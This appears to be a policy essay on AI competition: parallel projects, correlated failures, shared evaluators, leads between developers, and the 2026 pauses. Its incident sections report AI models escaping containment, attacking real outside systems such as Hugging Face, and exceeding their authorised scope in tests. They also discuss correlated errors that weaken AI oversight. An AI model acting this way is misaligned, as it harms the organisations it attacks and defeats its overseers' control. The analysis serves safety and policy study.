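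| Projects | At least one safe design | At least one disaster | Disaster at every project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 51% | 10% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 66% | 14% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 76% | 19% | 0.0006% |
| 7 | 92% | 30% | almost 0% |

Each extra project adds less benefit than the one before but almost the same amount of danger. The fourth project adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a safe design and 4 to the chance of a disaster. The seventh raises the chance of a disaster slightly more than the chance of a safe design. The best number of projects in this example is four if a disaster is twice as bad as a safe design is good, and zero if it is ten times as bad.

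### Best shot and weakest link

Economists call something a public good if everyone benefits from it, including people who did nothing to provide it. They traditionally assumed that the amount available is the sum of what each person contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, analysed two other rules. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when many teams look for one cure. Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest counts, as when each villager maintains one stretch of a sea wall and the water comes in at the lowest point.

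The two rules also affect how hard people try. A villager who neglects his stretch gets flooded no matter how well his neighbours build, so he can't leave the work to them. A team looking for a cure can leave the work to other teams, because its own work adds nothing if one of them succeeds. Hirshleifer showed that people tend to provide far too little of a best-shot good, and that the shortfall is much smaller for a weakest-link good. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* with players who contributed in turn, and the results strongly confirmed it.

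A safe design that every developer could copy is a best-shot good. Each developer is tempted to let the others look for it, so a fourth project may add less than the 10 points in the table.

Preventing accidents is closer to a weakest-link problem. Suppose two careful laboratories each run a 1 per cent risk of causing a disaster and a third runs a 20 per cent risk. The chance of at least one disaster is 22 per cent. That chance would fall only to 20 per cent if both careful laboratories eliminated their risk, but to 7 per cent if the reckless one cut its risk to 5 per cent.

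Hirshleifer's result suggests that developers may have good reason to be careful, but only if they expect their rivals to be careful too. A villager looks after his stretch of wall only if he expects the others to look after theirs. Similarly, a developer gains little from caution if it thinks a reckless rival will ruin everybody anyway.

Some research is dangerous if it succeeds. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) thinks science is likely to eventually discover "recipes for ruin", which are cheap, simple procedures that would let a small group do catastrophic damage, similar to Bostrom's black ball. Only one researcher has to find such a recipe, so parallel research makes the discovery more likely, just as it does for a cure. Trying a wider variety of methods increases the risk further, because researchers then search more of the places where a recipe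 might be.

### The case for trying several methods at once

The classic argument for parallel research comes from the Cold War. Economists at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, objected to planners specifying a whole weapon system before anyone knew what would work. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) used a mathematical model to study how many competing projects to run. He found that the case for parallel work is strongest when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system.

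Nelson proposed starting several projects while they were cheap and dropping the weaker ones as estimates improved. According to RAND's summary of *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, this can work very well if early research removes much of the uncertainty. Nelson also assumed that time was short. With more time, it would be better to do more basic research before developing anything. Other RAND work suggested little gain from more than three or four parallel attempts.

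In the air force's case, the main cost of an extra attempt was money. When each attempt can also cause a disaster, trying the methods one after another may be better. Suppose each of the three AI projects in the example either produces a safe design, causes a disaster or achieves nothing.

| Result | All three at once | One after another, stopping at the first safe design or disaster |
|---|---|---|
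| A safe design and no disaster | 58% | 62% |
| At least one disaster | 14% | 10% |
| Neither | 27% | 27% |

Running three projects one at a time is safer because nobody has to run the second if the first one works. But it can take up to three times as long, and somebody must be able to make the later projects wait. A single director can order this, while three rivals would have to agree on who goes first.

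### The Manhattan Project's parallel designs

Nelson used the atomic bomb to illustrate the value of parallel work. In *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, Lenfle (2011) re-examined the Manhattan Project to see how its leaders managed the different methods after starting them.

A bomb could be made from uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.72 per cent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate. Plutonium is easier to separate, but scientists had discovered it only in 1941 and knew almost nothing about it. In October 1942 General Groves asked the scientists how accurately they could estimate the amount of material a bomb would need. He expected an error of 25 or 50 per cent, but they told him they might be wrong by a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer who must prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

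The project therefore pursued both materials, more than one way of enriching uranium, and several bomb designs. James Conant, one of the scientists overseeing it, had warned that discarding methods too early might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

By the summer of 1944 many of these efforts were going badly. The two enrichment methods in use had not produced uranium of the required purity. The favoured bomb design, which shot one piece of material into another, would never work with plutonium. According to Lenfle, the project therefore had no material it could use in that design, and it still needed a design for plutonium.

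The Manhattan Project's leaders recovered because they had kept other options open. Within two weeks, Robert Oppenheimer reorganised the Los Alamos laboratory around a backup plutonium bomb design that a small group had been studying. The project also added a third enrichment method and used the methods in sequence rather than treating them as competitors, with each plant passing its partly enriched uranium to the next.

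Lenfle concludes that running several methods in parallel requires strong management of the whole project. Somebody has to compare the methods, move people between them and notice when two would work better together. The Manhattan Project had a single owner for all its methods. Three rival companies could have built the same plants, but they would have had to negotiate before combining them.

Part of Lenfle's account nevertheless supports having separate owners. The project had rejected the third enrichment method at the start as less promising, but it was available in 1944 because the physicist Philip Abelson had been developing it independently for the US Navy. If Groves had controlled all American enrichment research, he might well have ended Abelson's work.

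The Manhattan Project was a famous success with almost unlimited funds, so it can't show how often parallel research fails. Trying several methods protected only against the risk of failing to build a bomb. If a nuclear explosion could have ignited the atmosphere, as Edward Teller feared, a different design would probably not have helped.

### When projects share a fault

Suppose three AI projects each carry a 5 per cent risk of disaster, and half of that risk comes from a cause they share, such as a flaw in a safety test they all rely on. There is then a 2.5 per cent chance of a common-cause failure, in which all three cause disasters together. Each project also has a separate risk of about 2.5 per cent.

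| Projects that cause a disaster | All risks independent | Half of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 90.2% |
| One | 13.5% | 7.1% |
| Two | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Three | 0.01% | 2.5% |

The average number of disasters is 0.15 in both columns, but a shared cause makes them more likely to happen together. The chance of at least one disaster falls from 14 to 10 per cent, while the chance that all three projects fail rises about 200-fold.

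A shared fault can therefore be better or worse than separate ones. If a single disaster would ruin the world, a second and third can't add much harm, so it is better for the failures to coincide. But if the projects could contain one another's accidents, a shared fault is worse because it removes most of that protection.

The argument that a thousand equal developers are safer than one leader has a serious problem if they all run copies of the same model. A failure that affects every copy may leave nobody able to respond.

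### Several owners with one method

Dividing research among more owners doesn't guarantee that they will try different methods. Suppose each method has a 50 per cent chance of being sound, and a team has a 60 per cent chance of success with a sound method and none with an unsound one. Each team then has a 30 per cent chance of success overall.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one safe design |
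|---|---|
| Three owners, each with a different method | 66% |
| One owner with three teams and three methods | 66% |
| Three owners, all with the same method | 47% |

The chance could never exceed 50 per cent if all the owners used the same method, even if there were a thousand of them. Using different methods raises that limit, and one owner can use as many different methods as three. Three owners have an advantage if a single owner would be too confident in one method to fund the others.

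Competition can increase or reduce the variety of methods that teams try. Suppose method A has a 50 per cent chance of working and method B has a 30 per cent chance, independently of A. Any team that uses a working method succeeds, and one of the successful teams, chosen at random, wins the whole prize.

- Two rivals both choose A. Each has a 25 per cent chance of the prize, and switching to B would reduce it to 22.5 per cent. The chance that anybody succeeds is 50 per cent.
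- A single owner with two teams tries both methods, which raises the chance of success to 65 per cent.
- If there are three rivals, one of them does better by choosing B, because A is too crowded. The chance of success is again 65 per cent.

In this example, competition between two rivals produces too little variety, and adding a third rival corrects this. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* uses another simple probability model to analyse the cost of such duplication, and concludes that some duplication is worthwhile when success is uncertain, but that competing firms may do too much of it.

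In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski proposes a new kind of competitor, a research commons that would give scientists from many institutions access to advanced models and large amounts of computing power. The commons would have less money than the biggest companies, and he thinks this could push its researchers towards designs and safety techniques that the companies overlook. He also argues that safety depends on error correction, and that medicine and aviation became safer because people could openly challenge assumptions.

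That is plausible, but the proposal would also create another institution at the frontier, with its own chance of an accident. Researchers could avoid much of this risk by testing unusual methods on small models, although some faults may appear only in large ones.

### How independent the AI developers are

The leading AI developers have different owners but much in common. Nearly all build on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and train their models on much of the same public text. They depend heavily on a few suppliers of advanced chips. Staff also move between companies, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The simple economics of research portfolios*, noted that such overlap is common in science and technology, where many possible approaches to a problem are public knowledge.

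Only some of these links make accidents more likely to coincide. A stoppage at a chip factory would delay several developers without making their systems dangerous. A hidden flaw in a shared training method could affect them all, as could a mistaken belief about safety that employees carry from one company to the next.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes. Among 71 models that answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models that answered another 12,032 questions, most of which had more options, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

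More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies. In the smaller group, agreement was about 13 percentage points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only 2 points higher when they had the same developer. In the larger group, agreement was 7 points higher when the models had the same developer, 8 points higher when they had the same architecture, and 5 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

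Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake, and accurate models would do this more often than poor ones. A badly worded question could also mislead many models for the same reason it misleads people. And shared mistakes on an exam don't prove that models would cause accidents together.

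Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms picked a language model at random to rank applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants randomly, only 0.3 per cent would have got none. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because even 20 excellent recruiters working independently would all reject some unsuitable applicants. But it shows that applying to more firms gives applicants little protection when the firms' models rank them similarly.

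The same difficulty arises when developers use one AI model to check another. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. Suppose two checkers each miss 10 per cent of dangerous faults. If their mistakes are independent, 1 per cent of the faults get past both, but if the second checker misses half of the faults that the first misses, 5 per cent do.

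### The test incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had entered outside organisations' computer systems during security tests. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, OpenAI and Meta made similar disclosures in the following days, and Google confirmed a case in September. The four companies appeared to have lost control of their models separately.

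All four companies had used the same contractor, the Israeli security company Irregular. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular confirmed the four companies' disclosures concerned the same issue. Two other groups of incidents from that summer had different causes.

| Developer | Where it happened | Irregular's test? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside evaluation | Yes |
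| OpenAI | Outside evaluation | Yes |
| Meta | Outside evaluation | Yes |
| Google | Outside evaluation | Yes |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute | No |
| OpenAI | Its own test, from which agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face | No |

OpenAI (2026) explained that Irregular had meant to isolate its test from the internet but misconfigured it. The test included an invented company whose name happened to match a real web address, and the model treated the real site as part of the exercise. The government institute, by contrast, had deliberately given the models internet access, and some of them went beyond what it had authorised. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test meant to contain them.

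If each of the four companies had an independent 10 per cent chance of such an incident in a given season, all four would have one in the same season only once in 10,000 seasons. Four similar accidents so close together were therefore a reason to suspect a common cause even before anyone knew about the contractor. According to Constantin, four independent failures would mainly concern the models' capabilities, whereas one badly configured test is mainly a problem of managing a supplier.

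Strong evidence links the incidents to a shared contractor and the same kind of configuration error. Anthropic later counted four incidents of its own and traced them all to one evaluation partner and a misconfiguration. The claim that all the incidents came from a single test scenario is less certain, because it rests largely on Irregular's own account. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular calls the public disclosures "not materially separate incidents" but gives no total. The company had earlier declined to say whether other clients were affected, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). The Record quoted Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who saw "a lot of marketing spin" in the company's report.

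The four disclosures are closer to one observation than to four as evidence of how well developers contain their models. They are still some evidence about the models themselves, because systems from four developers all attacked a real target after mistaking it for part of a simulation. Irregular says this happened in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. The models may have behaved alike because they had similar instructions, so the incidents add only a little to the evidence that AI systems share weaknesses.

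The pace of development may have contributed to the error. Irregular normally had 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, and Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. Close competition can therefore weaken a safeguard that several developers share, in addition to making each developer less careful with its own safeguards.

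### One evaluator for several developers

The companies are now turning to a small number of other evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both seek support from groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. If one of these groups has a blind spot, it could miss the same danger at several companies.

Yet giving each developer a different evaluator isn't necessarily safer. Suppose three developers build systems with the same dangerous fault, and each evaluator has a 10 per cent chance of missing it.

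| Arrangement | At least one dangerous system passes | All three pass |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator checks all three | 10% | 10% |
| Each developer has a different evaluator | 27% | 0.1% |
| Two evaluators check all three, and both must approve | 1% | 1% |

The table assumes that an evaluator who misses the fault once misses it every time, and that different evaluators make independent mistakes. If one dangerous release is enough for a disaster, a single shared evaluator is safer than three separate ones, because there is only one chance of a mistake. If harm follows only when all three systems fail, separate evaluators are much safer. A dangerous system is much less likely to pass if two evaluators check it, as long as they don't rely on the same tests.

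A shared evaluator can also correct a mistake for all its customers at once if it knows which ones were exposed. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* recommends recording the configuration used for each test, so that a customer can find out months later whether a newly discovered fault affected its results.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has signed agreements with four evaluators that will mostly do different jobs. For example, Apollo Research will look for models that might secretly work against their developer, while Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. Together they cover more kinds of fault than one evaluator could, but because they divide the work, fewer than four will check for any particular fault.

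## How large leads in AI are and what leaders have done with them

Outside evaluators supply most of what the public knows about how far apart AI developers are. They usually take a follower's newest model, find when the leader first released one equally good, and count the months between the two releases.

### How long a model stays on top

The research group Epoch AI combines each model's results on dozens of standard tests, or benchmarks, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). No later model had led for four months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model changed 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and the summer of 2026. The median leading model stayed on top for about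 seven weeks.

A company's lead can last longer than a model's, because the new leading model sometimes comes from the same company as the old one. The website Globaia, which uses the same index, counts 12 times since March 2023 that the lead passed from one company to another. If both counts use the same scores, at least five of the 17 changes were between models from the same company.

The time a developer spends at the top gives only a rough idea of how large its lead was. Globaia's figure is that the length of the tasks AI can do on its own doubles every four months. If capability doubles at the same rate, a developer seven weeks ahead would be about 1.3 times as capable as its rival. That lead might win customers, but it is far too small for the developer to dominate anyone.

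### How soon open-weight models follow

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones matters most for misuse, because nobody can recall a published model or control who runs it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats this lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. The institute estimated the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

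Preparation time helps only if repairs reach users before attackers can study them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment from October 2026 with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. Developers of the Firefox browser had found security flaws and published fixes, but had not yet sent the fixes to users. GLM-5.3 used the published fixes to locate the flaws and produce working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each.

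### The gap between American and Chinese developers

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the lag of open models overlaps with the lag between the two countries. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models itself. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. On cyber tasks it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February. The table sets these results beside other estimates from the same year, the last of them from ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*

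| 2026 | Who is behind | What the estimate covers | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months | CAISI |
| May | Best open-weight models | General ability | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| June | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months | CAISI |
| June | GLM-5.2 | Cyber tasks | About 4 months | CAISI |
| October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber tasks | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
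| December | Chinese developers | General ability | 6–7 months | ChinaTalk |

Other figures are very different. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that put the best Chinese model 3 per cent behind the best American one in October, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. The scores, 81.1 and 83.4, came from a single benchmark, LiveBench. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* compared the two countries on another index, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, a gap of 28 per cent.

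Much of this disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. A test can't measure the gap between good models once they all get nearly full marks. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 got 98 per cent on a public set of contest mathematics problems, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview got 95. But on an unpublished test, in which a model must rewrite a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and Mythos Preview 80.

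Developers can also tune a model for well-known tests, which makes Epoch AI's index overestimate some models. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The four-month gap that Epoch estimates could therefore be closer to eight months. The gap on private benchmarks may be somewhat overstated, because some testers run open models through outside hosting companies that may degrade their performance.

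A lag measures how long ago the leader passed the follower's present level, so even an accurate one doesn't show how long the follower will need to catch up. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But the frontier had meanwhile moved to 60. How long the follower will take to gain those nine points depends on how fast it improves from here.

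A follower can also be well behind and still dangerous. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a July test by British and American government evaluators of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If that is its true success rate, a user who ran it ten times would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. The simulated network had no active defenders, so real attacks would be harder.

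### The part of a lead that rivals cannot see

Public rankings leave out models that companies are still using only internally. Suppose one company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and its rival finishes and releases an equal one in May. The public sees a lead of one month, but the first company was four months ahead. If its staff used the model for research from January, the company may have widened its lead before anyone outside knew the model existed.

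The Next Web reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 722 mathematical papers written by a model it had not released. Outsiders can tell from the papers that the model is good at mathematics, but they can't place it on a capability index or work out how long OpenAI has had it.

Developers also limit what users can do with the models they do release. CAISI tested the leading American models with some safeguards off so that refusals would not lower their scores, but the public gets versions with those safeguards on. On dangerous tasks, the gap in ability between a company and its customers may therefore be larger than the gap between companies.

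### How many developers and researchers there are

The number of developers near the frontier depends on what counts as near. Early in 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could make models at or close to the frontier. By the autumn of 2026, Alberto thought that two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominated the frontier, as he wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A comparison by Tom's Hardware from November puts four companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta) ahead of every Chinese developer and names five Chinese companies trying to catch up.

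Two, four and nine are all reasonable counts of developers, depending on the purpose. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, only the gap between the first two developers affects how careful the leader is. To add up the chances of accident and misuse, we need to count everyone whose models could do serious harm, and Kimi K3's attack on the simulated network suggests that this includes developers some months behind. That number has grown. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from November 2025, it noted that more Chinese companies were reaching their country's frontier.

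The size of the research workforce is harder to measure, because a company's headcount includes lawyers and sales staff. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that DeepSeek had a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025. Yet its models were only months behind the frontier. This gives some support to the view that the number of researchers matters little, but a small follower can stay close partly because it learns from the work of thousands of people elsewhere.

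Headcounts also leave out research done by AI. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they are weak evidence about the exact share. But if the trend is real, computing power will become a better guide to the size of a research effort than headcount. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and argues that this increasingly allows it to run more AI researchers and more experiments at once.

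### A promise to pause that depends on a lead

Anthropic's own rules have linked its caution to its lead. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause development if the safeguards were not adequate. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

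The clause follows the logic of Armstrong and colleagues' model, but it may seldom require anything of Anthropic. If the leading AI model typically keeps its place for seven weeks, the company will rarely have a significant lead. Anthropic also has to judge its lead without seeing what its rivals have built but not released, and it may be tempted to assume that those systems are very capable.

### The pauses of 2026

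Later that year, both leading companies stopped some of their work anyway. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic announced its own in a post of 31 August. (Reinforcement learning, which appears twice in the table, trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.)

| Developer | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks in August |
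| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations, and reinforcement learning in its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinitely |

The companies stopped after accidents, including the test incidents of that summer. OpenAI paused in September after a research model escaped, using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

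OpenAI used the 11 days to have teams of AI agents look for other ways to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws and configuration errors that let them move between systems and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training, which is some evidence that even a short pause can improve safety. But the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a separate review, and they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for those weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

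OpenAI did not have a clear lead when it paused in September. On 7 September, its GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place at 53 points on the index run by the company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58, on 22 September, two days into the pause. Anthropic must have done nearly all the work on that model before the pause began, so the pause can't explain why it overtook OpenAI. Anthropic still held first place in late November.

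There is no clear sign that either company slowed down because the other had, or sped up to take advantage. Each seems to have reacted to its own accidents. But rivals did copy one another's promises. Amodei announced in September that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Alberto says Sam Altman soon committed OpenAI to the same. Hosting an evaluator slows a company much less than a pause does, so this example was easier to follow.

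These events are some evidence against the view that only a developer with a comfortable lead can be careful, but they don't refute it. OpenAI's pauses in August and September add up to about 25 days, roughly half the time that a typical model stays in the lead. A company might accept a delay of that length and still refuse to stop for six months. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a larger sacrifice, although a system that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product and could lead to legal action against its maker.

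### How much time a lead gives

Amodei wanted the industry to slow down for much longer than a few weeks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. He thought that progress would still seem fast. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his two reasons, that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He believed that "even an extra year or two", spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the danger. (Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.)

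Amodei also writes, in passages that Qian quotes, that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. He therefore wants that lead to be as large as possible. Anthropic has similarly argued that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it.

If the lead is six or seven months, it isn't long enough to cover a delay of one or two years, so the two parts of Amodei's argument don't fit together easily. Widening the lead first could make up some of the difference, and so could an agreement with China, which Amodei also proposes. His second essay on the subject, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

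ChinaTalk's article from December argues that a delay would shrink the American lead more slowly than Amodei assumes. Chinese companies stay close partly by training models on the outputs of American ones, which is called distillation, and by copying methods that others have already proved to work. The article estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven. If American companies held back their new models for another six months, Chinese companies would wait six months longer for models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change.

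A limit on computing power would set the United States back more, but perhaps by less than one would expect. Each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the one before. If a step takes ten times as much, a company that gives up half of its computers loses only about a third of a step. The article concludes that such a limit would shrink the lead but not eliminate it.

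Parrack reaches a similar conclusion from the ninefold advantage in computing power. According to Globaia, the computing power behind AI grows fivefold a year. At that rate, China would need about 16 months to increase its computing power ninefold, more than twice its present lag in models. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computers while the United States could not. If three American companies each had a third of the country's total and China put everything into one project, each company would have only three times as much computing power as China, or about eight months of growth.

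These forecasts of how Chinese companies would behave without a leader to follow are untested. The companies might also respond by doing more original research. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek has begun to move its software to Chinese chips, which suggests that it can adapt when it loses access to something it relied on. But in the same article, Tom's Hardware expects tighter controls on chips and distillation to widen the lag to as much as nine months.

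Qian doubts that a larger lead would persuade American policymakers to slow down. People in Washington told Qian that the United States should get further ahead so that it could be more comfortable pacing AI development, but nobody could say how far ahead would be enough. They remain afraid despite evidence that Chinese models are behind, because they look at other things, such as China generating about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian replies that industry uses most of that electricity and that China lacks the advanced chips to turn more power into useful computing.

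If Qian is right, the leader may never use its lead to take more care, because it may raise its estimate of the lead it needs whenever its actual lead grows.

### Whether there is a race at all

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the American law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson (2026) reject the idea that the United States and China are in a race. They argue that a race has a finish line, as the contest to land on the Moon did, whereas countries keep adding to their military AI abilities and being first brings only a temporary advantage. A country could make that advantage permanent only by conquering or crippling its rival, and Arbel and Tokson think anyone who has this in mind should say so openly.

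They add that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its rivals too. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek published a model of the same kind four months later. Rivals can also gain by copying a leader's models directly. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

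Arbel and Tokson concede that some technologies spread slowly. A few countries and companies have led for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, because both require huge investment and manufacturing skills that nobody can learn from a paper. AI may be partly like this, since its developers need enormous numbers of chips. The current US lead rests largely on those chips, so it could last longer than the o1 example suggests.

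The most important objection to Arbel and Tokson's argument is that an AI able to improve itself might turn a small lead into an enormous one, which would create something like a finish line. They answer that returns to research usually diminish and that chips and electricity would soon limit the leader, so followers would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. Yudkowsky and Hanson have long disagreed about the same question. Leads so far have lasted weeks or months, but people still directed most of the research during that period.

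Other critics accept that there is a contest but think people misdescribe it. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, distinguishes two contests. In the first, the United States and China are competing for global dominance, and being first matters. In the second, other countries don't need a frontier model of their own, because open-weight models close most of the gap within months. Kyle Chan told a US congressional committee that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and other services rather than reach AGI. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which abilities it must lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh industry and alliances.

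How careful the leader can be depends partly on whether the race is real. If China mainly wants useful products, an American company that pauses for six months risks losing sales, but no rival is about to seize a decisive advantage. But a country's aims can change, and Chan adds that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack as well as defence. Talk of a race can also start one. Arbel and Tokson warn that each side takes the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent and invests more in response. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's call for a slowdown as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep an American monopoly.

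## What policy does to the lead and to the number of developers

A government that fears a dangerous race can merge the developers, slow foreign rivals, encourage everyone to publish, or limit how fast anyone may develop the technology. None of these policies reduces all four harms, and most work only if somebody can check what the developers are doing.

### One project instead of several

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites this proposal and examines an extreme case in which the US government centralises frontier development.

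Such a merger would end the race among American companies and widen their lead over China. Parrack estimates that the merged developer would have nine times China's computing power for AI, more than any one American company could have.

Whether the merged project would be more careful depends on who is left outside it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a laboratory on its own accepts delay much more readily than a racing one, because it has no rival to beat and takes the whole hazard into account. A single worldwide project would therefore be in no hurry. But a Western project with an equally strong Chinese rival would still be racing. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two racing laboratories, compared with 75 per cent with three.

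Researchers at Forethought asked in 2024 whether there should be just one Western AGI project. They thought a single project would stop Western companies from racing one another but might intensify the race with China, so they were unsure whether it would reduce racing overall. They were also unsure whether it would improve security. They leaned against a single project mainly because it would concentrate power.

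That objection seems right. The people in charge of the only project would have exclusive access to the best AI, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe as one route to a coup. No domestic competitor would have systems good enough to stop them.

The effects on the other harms are mixed:

- **Accidents.** There would be fewer sites where something could go wrong, but one faulty safety test could affect all the work.
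- **Misuse.** RAND found that companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights without government help. A national project would have that help, although a thief who got in would find all the best work in one place.
- **War.** A project openly intended to reach AGI first would give China a reason for sabotage.

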